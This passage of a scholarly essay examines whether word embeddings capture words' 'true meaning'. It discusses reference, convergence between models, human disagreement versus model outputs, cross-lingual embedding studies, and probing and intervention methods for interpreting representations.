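Still, the theorem rules out only perfect success on every language in the family, and a person given only the test results would fail too. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about English, although they expect it to be harder than code. Their result is compatible with models that are right about nearly every sentence people write.

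### Postage stamps

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although there could be no such thing. Piantadosi and Hill also point out that postage stamps could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or, for intelligent ants, consist of a scent. Nobody who learns the phrase has considered all these cases. People know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in this role among other concepts. When credit cards became a form of payment, people could tell at once that a card would buy stamps.

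On this view, a system has meanings if its internal states are related in the right ways, and it can learn those relations from text because the people who wrote the text had concepts related in the same ways. The octopus would have part of the meaning of "coconut" but lack other parts, such as what coconuts look like. People in 1750 likewise had part of the meaning of "water" without knowing its chemistry. This seems to describe language models better than saying that they have no meanings.

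Piantadosi and Hill's other claim, that the right relationships let you determine the reference, is less clearly true. They let you identify stamps if you can already recognize letters and payments. But if every concept in the system is known only by its relations to the others, Newman's objection applies to the whole system. Piantadosi and Hill do not hold that extreme view, since they treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others.

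On their theory, a language model's words are meaningful, but the model doesn't set the standard for what anyone else means by them. A collector may think of stamps mainly as things to keep in an album, and a postal clerk as things to cancel. The two concepts have somewhat different roles. The theory describes both without ranking them, and it would treat a model's concept of a stamp the same way.

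### Why text resembles the world

Anders Søgaard, whom Ramidi and Scharp quote at length, gives a reason to think that the structure of text is not accidental. Words that people use together tend to refer to things that people experience together. Someone describing a hiking trip is likely to mention mountains, trails and camping, so a model places those words close together.

Ramidi and Scharp add that the things *cause* the pattern in the words, through the people who experience them. They suggest that a model's words have their meanings because the right co-occurrence patterns arose in the right way. This answers Newman's objection, because spoons and Belgium did not cause people to write about dogs and leashes. It also sensibly implies that "water" refers to XYZ on Twin Earth, where XYZ caused the texts about "water".

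But the two planets' vectors are identical and concern different liquids only because they have different histories, so structure alone does not determine what they are about. The causal link is also loose because, as Williams notes, people constantly write about things that are absent, imaginary or false. Ramidi and Scharp present their account as a sketch and do not say in detail which causal histories are the right ones.

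### Reference from a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe part of this history. In their example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano even though his only real belief about the man is wrong. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything about anyone.

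Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Putnam's word "elm" refers to elms for the same reason. A language model's training text is also full of words with such histories, so the model's lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that its words refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to the community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that borrowing a word's reference requires intending to use the word as others do, a condition it attributes to the philosopher Saul Kripke. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a modest version of this condition, which young children can meet without being able to think about reference. They do not claim that models meet it, but they warn against asking more of models than of children.

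Their example also answers the common argument that language models' mistakes show their words don't refer. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) attributes models' false statements to a theory of meaning that leaves out reference. Poor access to facts may well explain such errors. But Luke's sentence is false because it is about Peano, so his error is no evidence that "Peano" fails to refer.

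If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the words a model produces have a "true meaning" in the sense of a fact about the world, so "banyan" in its output refers to banyans. But that reference comes from the community and its history with the trees, so it would stay the same even if retraining changed every vector in the model. Referring to banyans also doesn't make the model an authority on them, just as Luke refers to Peano as successfully as any historian does but is still wrong about him.

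### From shared structure to fundamental reality

Ramidi and Scharp accept that different models share structure but deny that this reveals the fundamental nature of reality. They distinguish five claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflate.

| Claim | What it says about the structure that models share | Which claim it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | It exists | None |
| Convergence | It is growing | Alignment |
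| Accuracy | It represents the world accurately | Alignment |
| Increasing accuracy | It is becoming more accurate | Accuracy |
| Platonic | It represents the fundamental structure of reality | Accuracy |

Evidence for the claim in one row is not evidence for the claims below it. Models could become more alike without becoming more accurate, for instance by learning the same popular errors. Ramidi and Scharp defend the first claim, reject the last and take no position on the other three.

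They give four kinds of counterexample to the Platonic claim. "Dragon" has a stable place in the shared structure, but there are no dragons for it to represent. "The", "and" and "if" also have vectors but don't seem to be about anything in the world.

Words for heat and cold raise a different problem, because a word like "warm" may describe how people experience water more than how the water is. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in room-temperature water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. Similarly, "tomorrow will be twice as hot as today" is true in Celsius if the temperature rises from 5 to 10 degrees, but false in Fahrenheit, where the same change is from 41 to 50.

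The last counterexample is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue". In Ramidi and Scharp's version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. "Grue" looks like an artificial compound of simpler ideas to us, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before then. Which words seem basic depends on the vocabulary one starts with. For all we know, many ordinary words would need equally awkward definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental, and a stable vector for "green" does not rule this out.

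These examples refute the claim that *everything* in the shared structure represents something fundamental. A defender could claim instead that some of it does, but would then need a way to tell which parts, and alignment scores do not provide one. Huh and colleagues may not need the strong claim. Landau and Keren observe that the hypothesis can also be read more weakly, as the claim that models converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data. This reading avoids all four counterexamples, but it concerns "true meaning" only in the statistical sense.

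### A practice at one moment

*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics behind it but interprets them differently. The mathematics concerns only relations between items and does not require an ideal object behind the data.

The paper's alternative draws on Wittgenstein's later work. Categories are useful ways of compressing experience. Their members are linked by family resemblance, overlapping in various ways without all sharing one feature, as in Wittgenstein's example of games. Images and text match because people connect them in what they do, within limits set by the physical world. On this reading, models converge on a system of use that keeps changing, so their shared structure reflects that system at one point in time.

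This reading handles Ramidi and Scharp's examples well. People have settled practices for telling stories about dragons and for using "the", so both words can have a stable position without representing anything fundamental. It is a less natural reading of the models of atoms and molecules that also came to resemble one another, since human practice has much less influence on how atoms behave.

On this view, the "true meaning" of a word is a shared convention at a particular time. In a model trained only on text from before 2006, when Twitter began, "tweet" would be close to words for birds and their songs. Even if the vector perfectly captured how people had used the word up to then, within a few years it would miss the word's most common use.

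## When disagreement with the model is called error

The fifth step of the argument is that a use or judgment is wrong if it departs from the model. If so, someone could settle a dispute over a word by looking up its vector.

### The case for trusting the model

A defender of embeddings can argue that people are unreliable judges of words because they get tired, misread questions and have met only a small part of the language. An embedding draws on millions of uses, mostly by people trying to be understood rather than to theorize about words. Suppose a single judgment is typically off by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the mistakes are independent and lean neither way, an average of 10,000 judgments is typically off by only 0.2/√10,000, or 0.002. By this reasoning, it would be odd to trust one person's view over that average.

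The idea dates back to at least 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the mean judgment of competent critics as the true judgment of a student's essay, and departures from the mean as errors. Similarly, dictionary makers check their own intuitions against large collections of text.

This reasoning is sound when everyone is estimating the same thing, such as the weight of an ox, but when people mean different things by a word, averaging only blends their meanings.

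### The circle

"Fly" and "baseball" had a cosine of 0.01 in the vectors that Landauer and Dumais trained. Suppose a baseball fan says the two words are closely related. The fifth step would then run as follows.

1. The embedding gives the word's real meaning.
2. The fan's judgment conflicts with the embedding.
3. So the fan is wrong.

The first premise is the original argument's fourth step, which is still in dispute. The fan's judgment is evidence against that premise, so using the premise to dismiss the judgment is circular.

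Anyone who argued this way could defend any vectors. They could give every word a random list of numbers, count the people who happened to agree as confirmation, and count everyone else as mistaken, so no judgment would ever count against the vectors. The argument also treats human judgments inconsistently. The best evidence for the fourth step came from tests that took people's ratings as the right answers, so anyone who relies on that evidence must also accept ratings as evidence against a model when they disagree with it.

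Using an instrument to correct a person's judgment is not always circular. A thermometer can show that a room is at 22 degrees even if someone in it feels cold, because people have checked thermometers against melting ice and boiling water. A defender of the model needs a similar check, one that does not depend on the judgment in dispute.

### Kinds of disagreement

People can differ from a model, or from one another, for many reasons.

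| Kind of difference | Example | What would reveal it | Is the speaker wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Clicking "whale" while meaning "penguin" | The person takes it back on review | Yes, by their own standard |
| Inattentive rater | Giving every pair of words a 5 | Erratic repeats, failed check questions | The answers are not evidence either way |
| Several senses | "Glass" as a material or a tumbler | The difference disappears once the sense is clear | No |
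| Dialect | "Biscuit" in Britain and the United States | The difference follows region or community | Not by the standard of their own dialect |
| Stable individual concept | Whether seals are graceful | Each person repeats the same answer | Repetition alone cannot settle it |
| Expert and lay use | Whether a tomato is a fruit | The difference follows training and setting | Only if the expert standard applies |
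| Change over time | "Awful" once meant "awe-inspiring" | The difference follows the date of the text | Not by the standard of their own time |
| Different languages | Hungarian "hét" means both "seven" and "week" | The difference follows the speaker's language | No |

The right standard can depend on the purpose. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recall that the US Supreme Court classed the tomato as a vegetable for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words rather than the botanical one. A botanist who calls a tomato a fruit and a customs officer who taxes it as a vegetable can both be using the word correctly.

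A defender can treat every row of the table as noise only by assuming, as structuralists do, that all speakers share one system. Arseniev-Koehler notes that critics have long questioned this assumption because people use words and other cultural symbols in strikingly incoherent ways.

### What a "true score" is

Statisticians also talk about truth and error in people's answers, in terms that seem to help the defender. Classical test theory, the traditional theory of psychological testing, starts from the equation

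observed score = true score + error

According to Brennan (2021), most accounts define the true score as the expected value of the observed score over repetitions of the measurement. If we could ask one person the same question many times, with no memory of the earlier answers, their long-run average would be their true score, and the error in any one answer would be its distance from that average. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of someone who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours on one occasion and four on another.

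A true score in this sense is only an average of the answers a person would give. If a bathroom scale always reads 2 kilograms too high, the true score of the person standing on it is 2 kilograms more than they weigh. Some psychometricians have used the phrase "Platonic true score" for the actual value that a test is supposed to capture, but classical test theory does not provide one. Borsboom (2017) treats the true score model and the latent variable model as two separate theories of measurement, and the third step of the argument needs a latent variable.

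In a psychological test, the true score belongs to the person. When researchers apply the same theory to several people's labels for a sentence or ratings of a word pair, they usually assign the true value to the *item* instead. Because the item has only one value, any lasting difference between two people is error by definition.

Chew and colleagues describe an alternative, in which the true label of item j for person i is

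μ(i,j) = μ(j) + δ(i,j)

Here μ(j) is the interpretation of item j that people share, and δ(i,j) is a stable difference in how person i interprets it. Data can show whether such differences exist, but whether to call them errors depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Someone who wants to predict the average rating can reasonably treat δ as error, but that does not make the average the correct rating.

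### Half say 0.9 and half say 0.3

Suppose a population rates how similar "penguin" is to "bird". Half give ratings around 0.9, perhaps because they are thinking of biological classes. The other half give ratings around 0.3, perhaps because they are thinking of small things that fly and sing. The model gives 0.6, which is the average of the two groups but matches nobody's rating.

A single round of ratings cannot show whether the 0.9s and 0.3s are noise. Everyone might waver between the two answers, or two groups might each hold a settled view. Researchers can find out by asking everyone again.

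| | Two settled groups | One wavering population |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | Half about 0.9, half about 0.3 | Half 0.9, half 0.3 |
| The same person's second rating | Usually within 0.1 of the first | 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chance |
| Variance between people | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance within each person | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Share of variance between people | 97% | 0% |

In the first column, each person's average is 0.3 away from the population's average of 0.6, so the variance between people is 0.3² = 0.09. If a person's own ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance within each person is 0.05² = 0.0025. Differences between people therefore account for 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0025), or about 97%, of the total variance. Classical test theory calls this share the reliability of the ratings. If the errors in the two rounds are independent and equally large, the reliability equals the correlation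 between first and second ratings, so researchers can estimate it without knowing anyone's true score.

The model's 0.6 is correct for the wavering population, where it is everyone's true score, but it is 0.3 away from everyone's true score in the two settled groups. Collecting ratings from 10,000 people in those groups would give the average a standard error of 0.003, but bring it no closer to what any of them thinks. A real model would learn from what the groups wrote rather than from their ratings, and its figure might not fall exactly halfway between them, but it would still have to give one figure for both groups.

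Repeating a question distinguishes a person's settled judgments from noise, but it doesn't show whether those judgments are correct, because someone can classify penguins as fish every time.

### Asking about finches twice

Marti and colleagues ran an experiment along these lines with 1,799 people. Each person got one target word, naming either an animal or an American politician, and answered questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Everyone answered each of the 36 questions twice.

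People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. If they all shared one view and differed only through slips, two different people would also match about 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues put the agreement between people at 50% on average, and as low as 33% for some words. These figures are hard to interpret because, if a share p of people choose one of two options, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%.

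The better evidence comes from their statistical model, which groups people with similar answers. It accounts for how often people contradict themselves, and it favours fewer groups unless more of them explain the answers much better. With up to about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance that two people would be in the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

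To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If a sample contains many species seen only once, there are probably more that nobody has seen. In its basic form, the estimate is

groups found + [(n − 1)/n] · f₁²/(2f₂)

where n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If 90 people fall into 10 groups, four with one member and two with two, the formula adds about 4. With a refined version, Marti and colleagues got estimates of up to about 50 groups for a single word.

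In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and their answers produced similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich but disagreed about whether he is interesting.

The experiments have two weaknesses. People answered each question twice in one session, so some may have remembered their first answer. The groups may also have understood the question differently. One person might compare a seal with other animals by body shape and another by habitat, though both know the same facts about seals. *Avoiding Conflict* raises the reverse problem, that people can give matching similarity judgments without having the same concepts. But even if the groups differ only in how they judge similarity, most of that difference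 is not due to slips. That matters for the fifth step, which compares a person's judgment of similarity with a cosine.

Marti and colleagues also asked people to guess how many others would agree with each answer. For most questions, people guessed around two-thirds, even when almost nobody agreed. This supports the defender on one point, because a speaker's feeling that "everyone" uses a word a certain way is poor evidence that everyone does. But anyone who wants to correct the speaker probably has the same bias.

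### Annotators who check their own work

Researchers who pay people to label text have a practical reason to separate errors from real differences, since the labels are used to train and test models. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) reports that annotators disagree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, even in tasks that don't seem subjective. It also notes that dataset makers commonly remove disagreement. When they do, a model's success on the remaining labels cannot show that each item had only one right answer.

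*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tests for labeling errors without relying on a majority. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first statement supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a short explanation for each. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error only if no one who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

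One pair of statements shows how this differs from a majority vote. The first says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the first supported the second, apparently after misreading cents as dollars, but later rejected the explanation they had given, as did everyone else. Another thought the statements contradicted each other and also later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. Both labels were errors by the annotators' own later judgment, but only the first was an error by majority vote.

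In a second round, annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (89%), but 188 of the 500 items had at least one error. After Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the errors, the items still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary text would probably produce less variation. The annotators also saw one another's explanations in the second round, so some of the "errors" may be changes of mind.

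Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgments under two definitions of error. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, the items differed more than the annotators did, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in the log odds of an error. The annotators differed far more than the items (1.19 and 0.05) when an error meant a label whose explanation its own author later rejected. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error under the first definition, but about two-thirds the odds under the second. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the annotators' own labels to identify ambiguous items. Still, annotators were often content with an interpretation that departed from the consensus.

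Some annotators also accepted each other's explanations more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that several coherent interpretations exist, but warn that a shared shortcut or shared training could produce the same pattern. With only four annotators, it is hard to tell these possibilities apart.

Other kinds of label show a similar mix. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. Errors are worth removing, but treating every disagreement as an error would be wrong in most cases.

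### Forty-one languages

Comparing languages is another way to test whether variation is noise. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared static embeddings of 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages.

1. For a word in one language, they found its 100 nearest neighbours among the words they could translate.
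2. They translated the word and its neighbours into a second language.
3. They calculated the correlation between the word's similarities to these neighbours in the two languages.
4. They repeated this in the opposite direction and averaged the two correlations.

For example, "beautiful" and "colourful" have a similarity of 0.55 in English, but their French translations have a similarity of 0.22. Differences like this lower the correlation. Words for numbers, time and close relatives matched best across languages, many with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37 and "feather" scored 0.12.

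The low scores follow a pattern that noise from a crude method would not produce. Thompson and colleagues found that words matched better between languages whose speakers had similar cultures, lived closer together or shared more history. Together these factors explained about 36% of the variation.

Some of that pattern may reflect topics rather than meanings. Most of the text came from Wikipedia, and people in different countries write about different things. The main results also held with film subtitles, which weakens this concern. But the scores correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate each other, so they are a rough measure of differences in meaning.

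Thompson and colleagues also compared English with itself, using models trained on two different collections of text. The average score was 0.53, with 0.98 for "thirty" and 0 for "rustle". Someone who disagreed with the first model about "rustle" might agree with the second. Anyone calling that disagreement an error would need a reason, other than the vectors themselves, to treat one model as the standard.

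Lewis, Cahill and colleagues compared 35 languages in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023). They sorted words into clusters such as food or religion, and found that distances within a cluster correlated more strongly across languages than distances between clusters. The difference in correlation was consistent but small, at 0.038 in Wikipedia and 0.058 in a collection of English essays.

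The essays are especially relevant to the fifth step. Native speakers of 35 other languages wrote 38,500 of them for an English exam, on a shared set of 28 topics. Everyone wrote in English, so the results do not depend on translation. Essays by people with the same native language were more like one another than like other essays. The effect was weaker in essays with high marks but did not disappear. About 1,100 short essays per language is very little text for training word vectors, so the figures for individual words are probably unreliable.

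Some departures from English in such essays would be real errors. Italian "impressionato" is more negative than "impressed", so an Italian speaker might write "I was impressed by the crash" to mean "shaken". But suppose a learner tends to mention justice when writing about family, and native speakers seldom do. The learner's vectors for "justice" and "family" would be closer together than the native speakers' vectors, though every sentence might be perfect English.

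Lewis and colleagues found that concrete words match better across languages than abstract words do, while Thompson and colleagues found no such relationship. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to their larger sample of 10,000 words and to comparing each word with distant words as well as near ones.

Languages have a good deal in common, but how far a speaker seems to depart from the common pattern depends on the words the researcher uses for comparison. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared 53 languages by how close each word was to words for 13 basic aspects of experience, such as colour, taste and emotion. The average correlation between languages was about 0.56, compared with 0.40 when they used the whole vocabulary and 0.32 when they used each word's nearest neighbours. Differences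 in climate explained some of the remaining variation, even after they accounted for geography, culture and the relationships between languages.

Communities within a language also differ systematically, as do the groups that Marti and colleagues found. A defender who says that each language has its own true meanings would have to explain why differences within a language are errors when differences between languages are not.

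### What happens when the corpus changes

Philosophers know an older version of this problem as the instability objection to *holism* about meaning, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to the other words in a language. If it depends on all of them, changing one word changes every meaning. No two people have exactly the same vocabulary, so they could never mean the same thing by any word. Combined with the fifth step, this form of holism would make everybody wrong about every word, since nobody's vocabulary exactly matches a model's.

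Grindrod and colleagues reply that instability can be *absolute*, a change in a vector's position, or *differential*, a change in the distances between words. They argue that only differential instability matters for communication, so rotating the whole space would be harmless.

They then measured differential instability by adding a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words to Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words. "Know" appears 1,405 times in the novel and 3 times in the story. Its cosines changed slightly, but its nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. "Glass" appears twice in the novel and five times in the story, which is set in a café. Its nearest neighbours changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter".

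The pattern was similar when they added a 21-million-word encyclopedia of philosophy to 143 million words of Wikipedia. "Can" hardly changed. "Atomism", which appeared 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia, lost "hegelian" and "structuralist" from its ten nearest words and gained "stoics" and "metaphysics". Some of this could be the usual variation between training runs.

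Grindrod and colleagues see this sensitivity as an advantage because it lets a model register new uses of a word. This is a good defence of embeddings as descriptions of a corpus, but the same sensitivity makes them a poor standard for correcting people. A philosopher whose use of "atomism" conflicted with the first model might have matched the second, though nobody's use of the word had changed. Specialist terms are often rare in general text, so the model is least stable for many of the words that experts know best.

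If meanings only have to be similar, communication can be more or less successful. In an example from Grindrod and colleagues, a guest says they like peas, and the host serves marrowfat peas, which the guest dislikes. Grindrod and colleagues suggest finding out how much difference people tolerate by observing when they complain. Communication failed at the dinner, but neither the host nor the guest misused the word "peas".

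### Arthritis in the thigh

Tyler Burge's "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) offers the best philosophical support for correcting speakers. Burge describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and tells a doctor that it has spread to the thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. The patient accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with the thigh.

Burge argues that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about a private concept that also covers thighs. The correction was relevant because the patient meant by "arthritis" what doctors mean by it. Burge then imagines a community in which doctors also apply the word to pains like this one. A patient there with the same history and feelings would have said something true.

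So a speaker can be sincere, consistent and wrong about a word, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a stable personal concept can never be mistaken. However, the patient is wrong because doctors use the word differently and the patient defers to their use. How often "arthritis" appears near "thigh" is irrelevant. If thousands of people wrote online about arthritis in their thighs, the vectors for the two words would move closer together, but all those people would be making the same mistake.

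Frequent use and correct use can also differ for ordinary words. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* examined vectors built from more than 630 billion words and found that "person" was closer to "man" than to "woman". Women are people just as much as men are, so someone who judged "man" and "woman" equally close to "person" would disagree with the model without misunderstanding any of the three words.

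Burge later argued that even experts and shared definitions can be wrong. In "Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind" (1986), he imagines someone who knows that people define sofas as furniture for sitting on but suspects that sofas are really works of art or religious objects. The theory is false, but other speakers can understand and test it. If it had been true, the accepted definition would have been wrong. Treating every departure from common use as an error would rule out such discoveries in advance.

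People also defer to experts more on some words than on others. Most patients want to use "arthritis" as doctors do. Marti and colleagues cite a finding that philosophers attribute knowledge differently from other academics, but few people would let a philosopher correct their use of "know" in a sentence like "I know where my keys are."

### What an error claim has to show

Calling a departure from the model an error is justified when the following conditions hold.

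1. **The speaker and the model answer the same question.** They use the word in the same sense, and any comparison between words is of the same kind.
2. **The judgment is settled.** If the speaker takes it back on review, it was a slip, and the speaker's own standard is enough to show that.
3. **The word has a standard outside the model that applies to this speaker.** The patient meant to use "arthritis" as doctors do. A customs officer has to follow the law on tomatoes, whatever botanists think.
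4. **There is independent evidence that the standard supports the model on this point.** The best evidence is to consult the standard directly, by asking a doctor, for instance.
5. **The model's answer is dependable for this word.** It stays much the same with new training runs and reasonable changes of corpus, and it is not an average of groups that use the word differently.

When nobody can consult the standard directly, the model's past record can serve as evidence for the fourth condition. Suppose researchers have checked a model against doctors' use of medical terms and found that it answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while patients answer 80% correctly. If the model's mistakes are independent of the patients', the model is right and the patient wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. When the two disagree, the model is therefore right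 in 19 of 23 cases, or about 83%. This is a good reason to check the patient's usage, and it isn't circular, because the model was tested against doctors' usage.

The same model would be a poor way to check a specialist who is right 99% of the time. The model would be right and the specialist wrong in 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% of cases, while the specialist would be right and the model wrong in 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95%. So when they disagreed, the model would be right only about 16% of the time.

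Nobody could build such a record for the penguin ratings. A rater who denied that a penguin is a bird would be wrong, and zoologists could confirm it, but no fact of zoology makes the similarity between "penguin" and "bird" 0.6 rather than 0.3 or 0.9.

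## What evidence an interpretive claim needs

Using a vector as evidence against a speaker requires an interpretive claim, which is a statement that a learned representation means, encodes or stands for something. It is easy to slip from a weak claim to a strong one. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* gives the cosine of "scientist" with "researcher" as 0.767, with "smart" as 0.204 and with "instead" as 0.036. These cosines measure how similarly people use the words. The study treats them as an approximation of how similar the *concepts* are, citing the distributional hypothesis. That may be right, but the cosines alone do not establish it.

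The table lists five claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The vector predicts co-occurrence | Accurate predictions for text outside the training corpus | Predictions no better than word frequencies give |
| A property can be read from it | A classifier that finds the property in new cases and beats suitable controls | No classifier does better than the controls |
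| The model uses the property | Changing that information, and little else, changes the model's behaviour | The model behaves the same after an edit that removes every trace of the property |
| The vector represents the property | Evidence of use, and a standard by which the vector can be wrong | Correcting the supposed errors does not improve the model's answers |
| The vector is the word's meaning | Proof that the vector settles the meaning and that the meaning depends on it | The same vector with two meanings, or a new vector with no change in meaning |

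The claim about co-occurrence is the easiest to test. In the small corpus described earlier, "dog" and "bark" made up 20 of every 1,000 pairs, against 5 expected by chance. If the rate in new text from the same source is also about 20, the vectors have captured a pattern that holds for that kind of text, whereas a rate of about 5 means the pattern was a quirk of the training corpus.

We already have both of the results that would refute the claim that a vector is a word's meaning, namely the case of "water" on Twin Earth and the effect of window size on the vector for "dog". The three claims in between need more elaborate tests.

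### Reading a property from a vector

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from its vector. They might label thousands of words in sentences, train the probe on the vectors for some of them and test it on the rest.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what a good result establishes. The information that vectors h carry about a property Z is

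I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vector, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, a measure of its prediction error, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). For example, if half of all nouns are singular and half are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe then has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number. We learn much less from a probe that predicts poorly, because a better one might succeed.

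A flexible probe may do well by memorizing which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence. These labels don't reflect grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

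They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early model that produced contextual embeddings, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the large one can memorize nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A probe on ELMo's first layer was more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

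Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that vectors cannot contain information about random labels. The objection seems fair, since each label depends on the word's identity, which the vectors do contain.

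The evidence is much clearer in *Refit the Probe* (2026), which trained probes on networks that had to track whether a count was odd or even. Control probes, trained with labels shuffled between sequences, had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. Probes trained with the true labels were at least 99.97% accurate. It is hard to deny that these networks contained information about whether the count was odd or even.

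### Changing a vector and observing the model

A probe only finds a correlation, though *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often assume a linear probe finds the features that the model uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probing relies on the information in a state rather than on how the system uses it, but that interventions can help to check how it is used. In an intervention, researchers change a vector inside a running model and see how the output changes. A table of static vectors does nothing by itself, so a claim about use must be about a program that takes the vectors as input.

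Harding illustrates the test with BERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences. In "The man with the children ___ at us", it should rank "waves" above "wave". Suppose researchers think it does so because its vectors contain information about whether each noun is singular or plural.

1. They train several probes to read that number from the vectors.
2. They alter a vector so that all these probes become less certain, while probes for other properties, such as sentence structure, give about the same answers as before.
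3. They check whether BERT has become worse at choosing "waves".

If BERT makes new mistakes after an edit removes information about grammatical number from a vector, it was using that information. This inference requires the edit to leave other information intact, which is difficult because the same vector encodes many properties. An edit meant to remove number might also scramble the sentence structure, and the mistakes would then have a different cause. Harding suggests controlling for many properties and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size.

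The opposite mistake is to conclude from unchanged behaviour that a model does not use a property. *Refit the Probe* warns in its full title that removing a single direction from a vector is not a test of necessity. Suppose a model stores grammatical number twice, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular in both the first and second entries of each vector. A probe that relies on the first entry will be right every time. If researchers set that entry to zero, their probe will fail, but the model can still read the second entry and behave as before. A new probe trained after the edit would find the remaining copy. Harding also mentions that back-up mechanisms in later layers may compensate for the change.

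A direction may also work only on the text researchers used to find it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes this point in its title. Anyone who finds a direction for "truth" or "danger" with one wording should therefore test it on others before calling it the model's representation of either concept.

Even a successful intervention may fit more than one explanation. In "The man with the children", "man" is both the subject and the first noun, so a model that uses the subject's grammatical number would respond to the intervention in the same way as one that uses the first noun's. Sentences such as "Near the children, the man waves" can distinguish the two models, because the first noun is "children" but the subject is "man". Harding accepts that if two properties always occur together in the data, there may be no fact about which of them a vector represents.

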